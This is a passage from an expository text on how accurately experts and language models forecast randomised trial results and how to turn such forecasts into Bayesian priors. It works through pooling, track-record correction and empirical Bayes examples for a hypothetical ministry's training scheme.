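The analyst cannot get this correlation by comparing point forecasts across the panel. Economists who are optimistic about one arm are often optimistic about the other, so their forecasts would be correlated because of differences in temperament. That correlation does not show what any of them would conclude about the subsidy after learning that training alone had a smaller effect than expected.

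## How accurate forecasts of trial results have been

The ministry took its economists' forecasts at face value. Researchers have tested how safe this is by comparing thousands of such forecasts with the trials' results. A prior based on forecasts can be centred too high, because the experts expected too much of the programme, or have the wrong spread, because they were more or less certain than their accuracy justified.

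### A hundred projects on the prediction platform

DellaVigna and Vivalt compiled the largest record, which covers the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, posted from 2020 to 2024. It contains 53,298 forecasts on 1,482 key questions, by Vivalt's (2025) count, and results were available for 66 of the projects. The forecasts were too high on average but still a good guide to which effects would be large.

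These two findings are compatible. Suppose experts forecast gains of 4, 8 and 12 points for three programmes whose true effects are 2, 4 and 6. Every forecast is twice the true effect, but the experts have ranked the programmes correctly, and halving the forecasts would make all three right. The correlation between forecasts and effects is 1, because doubling every forecast does not change the correlation. The slope, meaning how much the true effect rises for each extra point of forecast, is only 0.5. A decision-maker choosing among programmes needs a high correlation, but the ministry is comparing a single programme with its cost, so it also needs forecasts of the right size.

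DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend shrinking forecasts by a formula that depends on the slope before using them. The slope can be below 1 even if forecasts are right on average. If experts' guesses contain random error, the highest forecasts will tend to be the ones where the error was positive, and the results will fall short of them.

DellaVigna and Vivalt could check forecasts against results for 66 projects, but another 34 had no results to compare. If researchers take longer to finish papers about programmes with disappointing results, forecasts were too high more often for the 34 than for the 66, and the true bias is larger than the measured one.

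### Who forecasts well

Academics did better than non-academics on the platform, though an earlier version of the paper's abstract described the difference as slight. Knowledge of the particular field did not improve accuracy. The gap between economists and the general public is much wider. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy with 3,133 participants. The households were far less accurate about both the average outcomes and the treatment effects.

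One reading is that knowing how trials usually turn out helps forecasters, and knowing the subject adds little. Some evidence from outside economics fits this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts of a randomised trial that tested whether language models help people with laboratory tasks. The 30 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in general, were more accurate than the 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

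In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, teams of social scientists predicted monthly trends for a year. Those with expertise in the subject did better than those without, but the scientists as a group did no better than simple statistical models or a sample of 802 members of the public. Predicting a trend is a different task from predicting a programme's effect, so this is weak evidence for or against the accuracy of trial forecasts.

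Statistical models can predict trial results better than experts too, when there are many earlier experiments of the same kind. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) compared how well five models, 53 experts and 500 laypeople predicted the results of a new set of experiments on group cooperation. The models, which had been fitted to an earlier set, were more accurate. Such a model would need hundreds of job-training trials that differ in known ways, which the ministry is unlikely to have.

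A forecaster's past record is a better guide to accuracy than a job title. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others, and they could identify a group who did consistently well. The platform's paid panel of regular forecasters was also more accurate than other users. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain this, because people outside the panel who forecast repeatedly were not more accurate in general. The organisers chose the panel's members and paid them, and either the selection or the payment could explain the difference.

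More confident forecasters on the platform were less accurate, so the ministry should not use an economist's stated confidence in place of a track record when deciding how much weight to give a forecast. Vivalt, who could follow individuals across studies, attributes this pattern to people who are habitually overconfident. If the same economist is sure about one arm of the trial and doubtful about another, that difference may still be informative.

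### The button-pressing experiment

An earlier benchmark comes from an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. Participants recruited online had ten minutes to alternate between pressing the "a" and "b" keys, scoring a point for each pair. They were randomly assigned to 18 arms of about 550 people each, which differed only in how they motivated people to keep pressing. DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 academics to forecast the average score in 15 of the arms, and 208 did so. The forecasters knew the results of the other three: 1,521 points with no extra pay, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points.

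The table lists the results from DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), with the highest-scoring arm first. The last column is the standard deviation of the experts' forecasts, which is the square root of their disagreement. Each result has a standard error between 23 and 32 points.

| Arm | Average score | Average forecast | SD across experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-cent bonus for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 | 2,007 | 132 |
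| 40 cents, lost if below 2,000 points | 2,155 | 2,002 | 144 |
| 40-cent bonus for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 | 1,955 | 150 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,057 | 121 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in two weeks | 2,004 | 1,933 | 142 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 1,941 | 179 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in four weeks | 1,970 | 1,895 | 163 |
| 10 cents per 100 points to charity | 1,918 | 1,997 | 197 |
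| 1 cent per 100 points to charity | 1,907 | 1,894 | 202 |
| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 | 1,967 | 253 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 | 262 |
| Told that many others passed 2,000 points | 1,848 | 1,877 | 209 |
| Promised a ranking against others | 1,761 | 1,850 | 234 |
| Told that the task matters | 1,740 | 1,757 | 230 |
| 40 cents as a gift, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 | 207 |

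DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, report a correlation of 0.77 between the average forecasts and the results. The forecasts were not too optimistic overall: relative to the unpaid arm, the 15 treatments raised scores by an average of 420 points, and the experts expected 379. The slope of results on forecasts, calculated from the table, is about 1.1, so the experts, if anything, underestimated the differences between arms. Their accuracy was probably due in part to having seen three of the results beforehand, from which they could judge the scale of the likely scores. Forecasters of a new social programme rarely have such information.

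The 4-cent arm was easy to forecast. The experts knew the results for 1 cent and 10 cents, so the 4-cent result almost had to fall between those two scores, 2,029 and 2,175 points. It was 2,132, an effect of 611 points over no pay. The average forecast was 2,057, an effect of 536, and the experts disagreed less about this arm than about any other.

For the 1% lottery, the experts had to rely on theory. A 1% chance of a dollar is worth 1 cent on average, as is a 50% chance of 2 cents. Psychologists and economists have often found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which would make the 1% lottery more attractive. The experts forecast 1,967 points for the 1% lottery and 1,941 for the 50% lottery. The actual results were in the opposite order, at 1,896 and 1,977. The forecast effect of the 1% lottery was 446 points, and the actual effect was 375. The standard deviation across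 experts was 253, double that for the 4-cent arm.

The largest error also involved a well-known theory. Some experiments had suggested that a tiny payment can reduce effort, because people stop working out of goodwill and start thinking about the money. Many experts evidently expected a similar effect from paying 1 cent per 1,000 points, and forecast a much smaller gain than the 362 points it produced.

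In this experiment, experts had smaller errors than PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample, but they were no better at ranking the arms. DellaVigna and Pope used measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to select the best non-experts, who then beat the experts on forecasts not used in the selection. Confidence was therefore somewhat useful in that study, especially among non-experts, unlike on the platform.

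### The gain from averaging

The average of the 208 forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the experts who contributed to it. This has to happen to some extent. Write $x_i$ for the forecast of expert $i$, $\bar{x}$ for the average of all $n$ forecasts and $T$ for the result. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2=(\bar{x}-T)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The left side is the squared error of a typical expert. The first term on the right is the squared error of the average forecast, and the second is the disagreement among the experts. Averaging the forecasts removes the second term and leaves the first.

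For the 1% lottery, the average forecast was off by 71 points and the standard deviation across experts was 253, so the mean squared error of individual forecasts was 71² + 253² = 69,050. Averaging the forecasts removed 93% of that squared error. For the 4-cent arm, where the experts agreed more, averaging removed 72%.

Across all 15 arms, the average squared error of the group forecast was about 12,600, and the average disagreement was about 37,400. The typical (root-mean-square) error was therefore 224 points for a randomly chosen expert and 112 for the whole panel. Most of the improvement came from the first few experts. The typical error would have been about 142 points for a random group of five, 128 for a group of ten and 120 for a group of twenty. Adding more experts of the same kind beyond that reduces the error very little, because the remaining error is mostly shared. The full panel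 of 208 was about as accurate as the average of four experts with unrelated errors would have been.

Averaging forecasts also helps in choosing between programmes. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used 9,295 forecasts that 863 academic experts made about seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The programmes ranged from psychotherapy to soft-skills training, and the outcomes included employment. Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time. The average forecasts of randomly drawn groups of 30 experts were right 86% of the time. If 30 people each had an independent 65% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. The groups fell short of that presumably because there were some pairs that most experts got wrong.

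Averaging forecasts does not improve accuracy when most of the error is shared. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, which are randomised trials of two versions of a web page or product. Each practitioner had run such tests for at least two years. Their predictions were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and the majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Even their most confident answers were right only 49.3% of the time.

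Yet the practitioners agreed with each other. The correlation $\rho$ between their answers was 0.54, and the number of independent experts that $n$ such people are worth is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{15}{1+14\times 0.54}\approx 1.8.$$

The forecasters had learned the same rules of thumb about what makes people click, but those rules did not predict the results of these tests. A ministry that saw 15 economists agree this closely would be tempted to adopt a very narrow prior.

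Prediction markets, in which experts trade on the outcome, may forecast slightly better than the average of a survey. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), the outcomes of 28 repeated psychology studies had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 with average survey answers (95% interval −0.12 to 0.58). The intervals are wide because there were so few studies, so the comparison does not establish that markets are better.

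### Optimism and the response to evidence

The button-pressing experts weren't too optimistic overall, but they were forecasting a short task with known reference points. Forecasts of more ambitious interventions have been less accurate. In the laboratory trial that superforecasters and virologists predicted, the median forecaster expected 12% of the group with only internet access to succeed at three core tasks, and 7% did. For the group that also had a language model's help, the median forecast was 27% and the result was 5%. The forecasters overestimated people's ability in general, but their much larger error was overestimating how much the model would help.

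The 280 academics and policy staff who forecast the Pakistani trial of recorded phone messages were also too optimistic. Among those who claimed expertise, neither the reminder about unanswered calls nor the pilot's null result reduced this optimism much, so warning the ministry's panel about optimism probably won't remove it. The ministry can instead use the record of earlier forecasts to correct the panel's forecasts afterwards, which doesn't require the experts' cooperation.

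A low success rate across a field can also suggest that its experts are too optimistic. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* notes that only 10 to 20% of the experiments that experts design at Google and Bing improve their main measure, though people presumably run most of them expecting an improvement. An analyst who knows the success rate of similar programmes can check whether a panel's forecasts imply a much higher one.

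In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested how well officials judge trial results without a formula, using experiments at workshops run by development banks. Participants stated their expectations about a programme, saw results from a study, and stated their expectations again. They changed their expectations more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, which Vivalt summarises as over-updating on findings with large confidence intervals and under-updating on findings with small ones.

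With the ministry's prior, which has a standard deviation of 4 points, a trial with a standard error of 8 should get a weight of 0.20, and a trial with a standard error of 1 should get 0.94. An official who gives every trial about half the weight would be swayed much too easily by the first and not enough by the second. The bias is worst for small trials, where the decision-maker most needs a prior. This is a reason to ask officials for their expectations in advance and then calculate the combined estimate. The asymmetry between good and bad news is another reason to write the prior down before the results arrive.

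### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have also begun to ask language models for forecasts. A model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so it could supply a forecast for every arm and outcome in a trial, including those too minor to put to a panel. An early test, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared models with 119 human experts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' average and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

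A high correlation is hard to interpret if the results might have been in the model's training data, because the model could have reproduced them without predicting anything. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used only papers whose results first became public after each model's training data ended. The models were given the researchers' registered plans and had no web access. They forecast 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all on randomised trials.

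The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers that appeared in May 2026 or later. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, but part of that is chance variation in the trials. To remove this, Vivalt subtracted the squared standard error wherever one was available, which left 0.0145, or a typical error of 0.12 standard deviations. Forecasting zero every time would have given a typical error of 0.20, and forecasting the mean effect in the other papers, 0.18.

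The slopes for the three newest models were between 0.86 and 0.90, so their forecasts need only mild shrinking. The models also gave ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, they contained it 65.3% of the time. Unlike the platform's forecasters, the models were less accurate when they expressed less confidence, with larger errors where their ranges were wider.

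To guard further against leaked results, Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press, and asked the models to report any results they had seen. They reported none for the papers she kept but recognised some from the papers she had excluded, which suggests that asking detects leaks at least some of the time. Each model still forecast more accurately than the mean of the other papers after she dropped up to half of the papers, starting with the ones it had forecast best, so leakage is unlikely to explain its advantage unless it affected most of the sample.

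Selection is a more serious limit for judging incomplete trials. The models drafted 14,103 forecasting questions from the plans for 39 papers, but only 5,307 could be matched with a reported result. Many of the rest were probably minor variations that no researcher meant to publish. Still, the record covers only effects that researchers reported, so a decision-maker who needs a prior for an unreported result has no direct evidence that forecasts by models or people are as good there.

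Vivalt compared the models with simple benchmarks, not with experts answering the same questions, so her results don't show that a model would beat the ministry's panel. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a language model allowed to skip half of the A/B tests scored 0.31 for agreement with the results, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 15 practitioners scored −0.03. That comparison favours the model somewhat, because the practitioners had to answer every test they did not recognise, but they did no better on the answers they were most confident in. Pooling models has the same weakness as pooling people, since 16 votes from language models were worth about two independent votes.

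A better comparison may come from a contest to forecast trials that have not yet reported results. According to The Agency Fund's *Forecast the results of social science RCTs*, it is due to open in December 2026 with a pilot prize pool of $500,000. Anyone may enter, using any method. Entrants will receive the trials' pre-analysis plans and submit a probability distribution for each outcome by March 2027. The organisers will remove any study that shares results before the deadline, to guard against leaked answers.

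Models already have a practical advantage when a ministry didn't collect expert forecasts before the results came out. Economists who have read the results can't make a forecast uninfluenced by them, but a model whose training data ended before the results came out still can, provided the trial description it is given doesn't reveal them.

### Errors in the centre and in the spread

For social programmes, a prior based on uncorrected expert forecasts will usually be centred too high. The ministry's forecast of 5 points should be lowered by an amount that depends on how its panel's earlier forecasts compared with results. In the button-pressing experiment, the experts' forecasts were slightly too low on average, which is a reason not to apply the same discount everywhere.

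The spread of the prior also needs correcting, and an analyst cannot tell from the experts' answers alone whether to widen or narrow it. In the button-pressing experiment, the typical standard deviation across the 208 experts was 193 points, which gives a standard error of 13 points for the average forecast. The average was off by 112 points. Using the standard error as the spread of the prior would therefore have made it about eight times too narrow, and using the standard deviation would have made it 1.7 times too wide. In the A/B tests, using the standard deviation would have made the prior too narrow, because the practitioners agreed closely on answers that were no better than guesses.

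The size of past errors is a better guide. If the ministry's forecasts were as accurate as GPT-6 Astra's, with a typical error of 0.12 standard deviations, the spread for its employment outcome would be 6 points instead of 4. The prior's share of the total precision would fall from 0.36 to 0.20. Even with the prior still centred on 5 points, the posterior mean would fall from 3.08 to 2.6 points, which is below break-even.

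A normal distribution with that spread would still have the wrong shape. If Astra's errors had been normal with the same average squared error, half of them would have been smaller than 0.098 standard deviations. The actual median was 0.053, because a few papers with very large errors account for much of the total squared error. Most forecasts were therefore closer to the results than that spread suggests, and a few were much further off than a normal prior would make likely.

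## Turning a set of forecasts into a prior distribution

Suppose the three economists on the ministry's panel forecast gains of 2, 5 and 8 points from the training scheme, each giving a subjective distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The ministry centred its prior on the average forecast, 5. The prior's spread is harder to choose, and in this example it determines whether the ministry adopts the scheme.

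### The mean and variance of the point forecasts

The simplest recipe is a normal prior with the same mean and variance as the point forecasts. Here the mean is 5 and the variance is

$$\frac{(2-5)^2+(5-5)^2+(8-5)^2}{3}=6.$$

This method needs only one number from each expert, so an analyst can apply it to any online survey. Kasy and Spiess use a version of it for their 208 forecasts.

The 6 measures only how much the panel disagrees, but a prior should describe how far the true effect might be from 5. If all three economists had answered 5, the recipe would give a variance of zero, and no trial could change the ministry's mind, even if each economist was very unsure.

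The practitioners who predicted A/B tests showed that experts can agree and still be wrong. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that economists' errors are also significantly correlated in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects quarterly predictions of unemployment, inflation and output. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists' predictions were noisy and biased in favour of interventions working. Comparing experts' forecasts reveals the noise but not the shared bias, because an error common to two forecasts cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

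### Adding each expert's own uncertainty

An analyst who has full subjective distributions can average them into an equal-weight mixture. Imagine picking one of the $n$ experts at random and then drawing an effect from that expert's distribution, which has mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$. The expected squared distance of the draw from the panel's average $\bar m$ is $v_i+(m_i-\bar m)^2$. Averaging over the experts gives

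$$\text{variance of the mixture}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2.$$

The first term is the average uncertainty of the individual experts, and the second is the disagreement between them. For the ministry's panel, the total is 16 + 6 = 22.

The table shows the result of combining each version of the prior with the trial's estimate of 2 points (standard error 3), with the mixture treated as a normal distribution.

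| Spread of the prior | Variance | Weight on the prior | Posterior mean | Chance of breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 6 | 0.60 | 3.80 | 66% |
| One typical expert | 16 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 51% |
| Mixture | 22 | 0.29 | 2.87 | 48% |

A ministry that adopts any scheme with a posterior mean above 3 points would adopt this one under the first two priors but not the third. The decision changes when the prior variance reaches 18. The divisor used to calculate the disagreement also matters a little. An analyst who treats the three economists as a sample from a larger profession would divide by 2 instead of 3, which raises the disagreement to 9 and lowers the first posterior mean to 3.50.

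The mixture counts both kinds of spread, which makes it too wide when experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, as Knüppel and Krüger show in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*. The squared error of the average forecast equals the experts' average squared error minus their disagreement. If the economists' stated variance of 16 is right, their squared errors average 16 over many such forecasts. If 6 is also the typical disagreement, the squared error of the average forecast must average 16 − 6 = 10. So the analyst should subtract the disagreement from the stated variance. The mixture adds it instead, so its variance is too large by 12. With a prior variance of 10, the posterior mean is 3.42.

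Knüppel and Krüger propose moving every expert's distribution to the common mean before averaging, which removes the disagreement between the experts' means. For the ministry, this gives a variance of 16, which is still 6 too high. But the method did better than the ordinary mixture in their simulations and in forecasts of inflation.

The result depends on the experts judging their own uncertainty correctly. Knüppel and Krüger consider this most plausible when each forecast comes from a statistical model, and they accept that the extra width can help when stated variances are too small. If the economists' true typical error is 5.3 points instead of 4, the mixture's variance of 22 is about right. If they are as overconfident as in the worst case Falconer and colleagues report, the variance should be about 64 and the posterior mean would be 2.4. The ministry cannot determine from the panel's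 answers which of these situations it is in.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Averaging the experts' distributions is called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them instead, after raising each to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. With weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the two rules are

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\tau)=\sum_i w_i f_i(\tau),\qquad f_{\text{log}}(\tau)\propto\prod_i f_i(\tau)^{w_i}.$$

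When the experts' distributions are normal, the logarithmic pool is also normal. Its precision is the weighted average of their precisions, and its mean is the average of their means, weighted by $w_i/v_i$. The three economists' pool therefore has a mean of 5 and a variance of 16.

The pooling rules differ most when experts rule out different outcomes. Suppose one economist has studied the curriculum, gives a large gain a 1% probability, and splits the rest evenly between harm and a small gain. Another has studied local employers, gives harm 1%, and splits the rest evenly between a small and a large gain. The linear pool gives a small gain 49.5%, the same as each economist did. The logarithmic pool gives it 78%, because it is the only outcome that neither economist thinks is very unlikely. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests this as a possible reason why logarithmic pooling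 typically does better on real data.

The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to low probabilities can also be a problem, however. If one expert leaves a bin empty on a chart, perhaps only because a single chip would have overstated its probability, the logarithmic pool gives that bin a probability of zero, whatever the others think. The logarithmic pool also favours confident experts, which is a drawback if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as DellaVigna and Vivalt found. If the economist who forecast 8 points had given a standard deviation of 2, the logarithmic pool's mean would rise from 5 to 6.5, while the linear pool's would stay at 5.

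*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that the linear pool's result depends on whether the analyst pools before or after using the trial's data. If the ministry updates each economist's prior separately, the posterior means are 2, 3.08 and 4.16, which average 3.08. If it pools first, the data also change the weights. The trial's estimate of 2 matches the first economist's forecast best, so the weights move from a third each to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, and the posterior mean is 2.84. The order would therefore determine whether the ministry adopts the scheme.

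Logarithmic pooling gives 3.08 either way, but its results depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. In the example of the curriculum and the employers, the pooled probability of a large gain is 11%, but it falls to 9% if the analyst first merges harm and a small gain into one category. No mathematical formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians reply that neither problem matters, because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one.

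A more useful basis for choosing is how much information the experts share. Linear pooling suits an analyst who thinks that one of the economists has the right distribution but cannot tell which. Logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one treats the economists as if they had all read the same evidence, so a hundred identical forecasts give the same prior as one. If the economists' errors were independent, the analyst could treat each forecast as separate data and add the precisions, which would give the prior a variance of 16/3, or about 5.3. When the experts share part of their errors, the analyst can divide 16 by the equivalent number of independent experts, using the same formula as for the A/B tests. With a correlation of 0.44 between their errors, the three economists are equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts, so the variance is about 10, as in Knüppel and Krüger's calculation.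 As more experts join, the variance falls towards a limit of 0.44 × 16, or about 7.

When experts hold different information, their average forecast can also move too little in response to it. Suppose two economists would both have forecast 5 points, but one learns that the trainers are excellent and the other that local firms are hiring. Each fact raises the forecast by 3 points, so both now forecast 8. Either pool has a mean of 8, which would be right if both had learned the same fact, but someone who knew both facts would forecast 11.

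The usual default is to weight experts equally, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that simple linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit. Letting experts weight themselves is risky because overconfident experts would gain influence, and Falconer and colleagues cite evidence that women rated their own expertise lower than men did. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) recommends using what the analyst knows about each expert's reliability while treating the weights as uncertain.

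### Correcting forecasts with a track record

If the panel, or a similar one, has made forecasts before, the analyst can use the errors in those forecasts to correct for much of the shared bias and overconfidence, which can't be seen in the current answers. The analyst regresses past results on past average forecasts and uses the fitted line to predict the new effect.

Write $f_k$ for the average forecast of past programme $k$, $\tau_k$ for its true effect, and $y_k$ for the trial's estimate, with standard error $\sigma_k$. Suppose that

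$$\tau_k=a+bf_k+u_k,\qquad y_k=\tau_k+e_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the part of the effect that the forecast misses, with variance $\omega^2$, and $e_k$ is the trial's chance error. A regression of $y_k$ on $f_k$ estimates $a$ and $b$. Its residuals contain both $u_k$ and $e_k$, so their variance is $\omega^2+\sigma_k^2$. The analyst therefore has to subtract the trials' sampling variance, as Vivalt did for the language models.

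Imagine that the ministry has records of eight earlier training schemes, each with a standard error of 2 points.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Trial's estimate | 1 | 5.5 | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The forecasts average 5 points and the results 3.5. The fitted line is $1+0.5f$, so a forecast of 5 becomes a prior mean of 3.5. The squared residuals add up to 60. Dividing by 6 (eight schemes minus the two estimated coefficients) gives a residual variance of 10, and subtracting the sampling variance of 4 leaves $\omega^2=6$.

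The line itself is uncertain too. Writing $s^2$ for the residual variance, $K$ for the number of past schemes and $\bar f$ for their average forecast, the prior variance for a new programme with forecast $f$ is

$$\omega^2+s^2\left[\frac{1}{K}+\frac{(f-\bar f)^2}{\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2}\right].$$

For a forecast of 5, the prior variance is 6 + 10/8 = 7.25. Combining this prior with the new trial gives a posterior mean of 2.83 points and a 47% chance of breaking even. Because the prior mean has moved from 5 to 3.5, the scheme is now more likely than not to break even only if the prior variance is below 4.5. An analyst who forgot to subtract the sampling variance would use 11.25 instead of 7.25 and get a posterior mean of 2.67.

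Chance errors in the past results don't bias the slope, because they are unrelated to the forecasts. Errors in the forecasts need no separate correction either, but only if the new panel resembles the old ones, so that the new forecast contains errors of the same kind. The average of three economists' forecasts, for example, is noisier than the average of thirty and needs more shrinking.

Eight schemes are too few to estimate the slope or the residual variance precisely. The slope of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.53, so the data are compatible with forecasts that need no shrinking and with forecasts that are useless for ranking schemes. The slope doesn't affect the ministry's prior mean, because a forecast of 5 is exactly average, but it would matter a great deal for a forecast of 9. The residual variance could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 48. If the sampling variance exceeds the residual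 variance, the subtraction gives a negative number, and an analyst who then set $\omega^2$ to zero would be treating chance variation in a small sample as proof of perfect forecasting. Estimating the slope and error variance from a larger record, such as the prediction platform's, makes them more precise but requires assuming that the ministry's economists make the same mistakes as the platform's users.

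With more data, the analyst can correct individual experts' forecasts before averaging them. Falconer and colleagues describe a method that uses each expert's past estimates, where the answers are known, to model that expert's biases and adjust new estimates. DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink forecasts and also give more weight to those likely to be accurate.

### A prior from past trials

The eight earlier schemes would be informative even if nobody had forecast their results. Empirical Bayes methods treat the true effects of similar programmes as draws from one distribution, estimate that distribution from past results, and use it as the prior for the next programme. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (Zhiheng You, 2026) develops this approach for choosing an experiment's design, but the same prior can also be used to analyse the results.

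In the normal version, the true effects have mean $m$ and variance $V$, so past estimate $y_k$ has variance $V+\sigma_k^2$. For a given $V$, the best estimate of the mean is

$$\hat m=\frac{\sum_k y_k/(V+\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_k 1/(V+\sigma_k^2)},$$

and the analyst chooses the $V$ that makes the past results most likely. The ministry's past estimates all have the same standard error, so $\hat m$ is their plain average, 3.5. Their variance around it is 69/8, or 8.6, and subtracting 4 leaves $V=4.6$. The posterior mean for the new scheme is 2.99, just under break-even. That prior is slightly too narrow because it treats the estimated mean and variance as if they were known, which matters less as the number of past trials grows.

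The empirical Bayes method is the track-record method without the forecasts. In the ministry's data, the forecasts account for only 9 of the 69 units of squared variation in results, so the two methods give similar priors for a scheme with an average forecast. For a forecast of 9 points, the regression gives a prior mean of 5.5, while the empirical Bayes prior mean stays at 3.5. Zhiheng You suggests extending the method to include the characteristics of each study. These could include a panel's forecast, and the regression would then estimate how much the experts know beyond the historical average.

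Empirical Bayes assumes that the new programme is as likely as any of the old ones to be unusually good or bad. The ministry's economists may have reason to think otherwise, for example because the new programme has better trainers. Empirical Bayes also requires comparable studies. For a prior on a cancer immunotherapy, Zhiheng You extracted 821 estimates from 87 trials in a public registry, but the prior for overall survival used only 71 estimates from 64 trials. Trials defined patient groups differently, reported several overlapping estimates, or measured outcomes on scales that could not be combined.

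If the ministry has only one relevant past trial, it cannot estimate $V$. The analyst can instead discount that trial with a power prior, which raises the trial's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 that the analyst must choose. For a normal estimate, a power of one half doubles the variance.

### Averaging over rival sources

Finan and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning about Treatment Effects with Prior Studies*, let the new data help choose between experts and earlier evidence. Each source supplies a normal prior, with its own mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\gamma_s^2$. The analyst updates each prior separately, then averages the posterior means using weights that reflect how well each source predicted the new estimate. If the sources start with equal weights, the new weight of source $s$ is proportional to

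$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma_s^2+\sigma^2}}\exp\left\{-\frac{(y-\mu_s)^2}{2(\gamma_s^2+\sigma^2)}\right\}.$$

This calculation is the same one that reweighted the three economists in the linear pool, but it reweights whole sources instead of individual experts. Suppose the ministry has its panel's uncorrected prior, an earlier trial in a neighbouring country, and a deliberately vague prior as a safeguard.

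| Source | Prior mean | Prior SD | Weight after the trial | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 5 | 4 | 0.32 | 3.08 |
| Earlier trial abroad | 1 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Vague prior | 0 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.83 |

The weighted average is 1.96 points, well below break-even. If the new trial had found a gain of 7 points, the weights would have been 0.56 for the panel and 0.21 for the foreign trial.

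Finan and Pouzo prove that, as the experiment and the informative sources grow together, the weight on biased sources shrinks exponentially. If at least one source is unbiased, the estimate improves faster than it would from the new data alone. If every informative source is biased, the weight shifts to the vague prior, and the estimate is about as good as it would be without those sources.

These guarantees require more data than many policy trials have. In simulations with 25 people per group, where the only informative source was biased and worth half as much data as the new experiment, the method's average error was 7% larger than the sample mean's. With 50 people per group, the difference nearly disappeared. But the biased source in those simulations was wrong by one standard deviation of the outcome, which for employment would be 50 percentage points. Economists who are too optimistic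 by 3 points are wrong by only 0.06 standard deviations, and a trial with a standard error of 3 points can barely detect an error that small. In the ministry's calculation, missing the estimate by 3 points reduces the panel's weight before rescaling by only about a sixth.

Finan and Pouzo also suggest taking an expert source's precision from the expert's own confidence, but this would give overconfident experts extra weight whenever their forecasts happened to fall near the estimate. Prediction error from a track record is a safer measure. Their method averages the sources, which has one advantage over multiplying them together. If the economists based their forecasts partly on the foreign trial, multiplying would count that trial twice. Averaging treats the sources as alternatives, so the overlap does not make the posterior falsely precise.

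### Several arms

With several arms, the prior needs a mean for each effect and a covariance matrix, which records the variance of each effect and how each pair moves together. Everything the trial can teach the ministry about the wage-subsidy arm, which never ran, comes through the covariance. Write $\Gamma_{11}$ for the prior variance of the effect of training alone and $\Gamma_{21}$ for its covariance with the effect of the subsidised version. After an estimate $y_1$ for training alone, the mean for the second arm becomes

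$$\mu_2+\frac{\Gamma_{21}}{\Gamma_{11}+\sigma^2}(y_1-\mu_1).$$

Suppose the three economists forecast 5, 8 and 11 points for the subsidised version, each 3 points more than for training alone. The covariance matrix of their point forecasts is

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&6\\6&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

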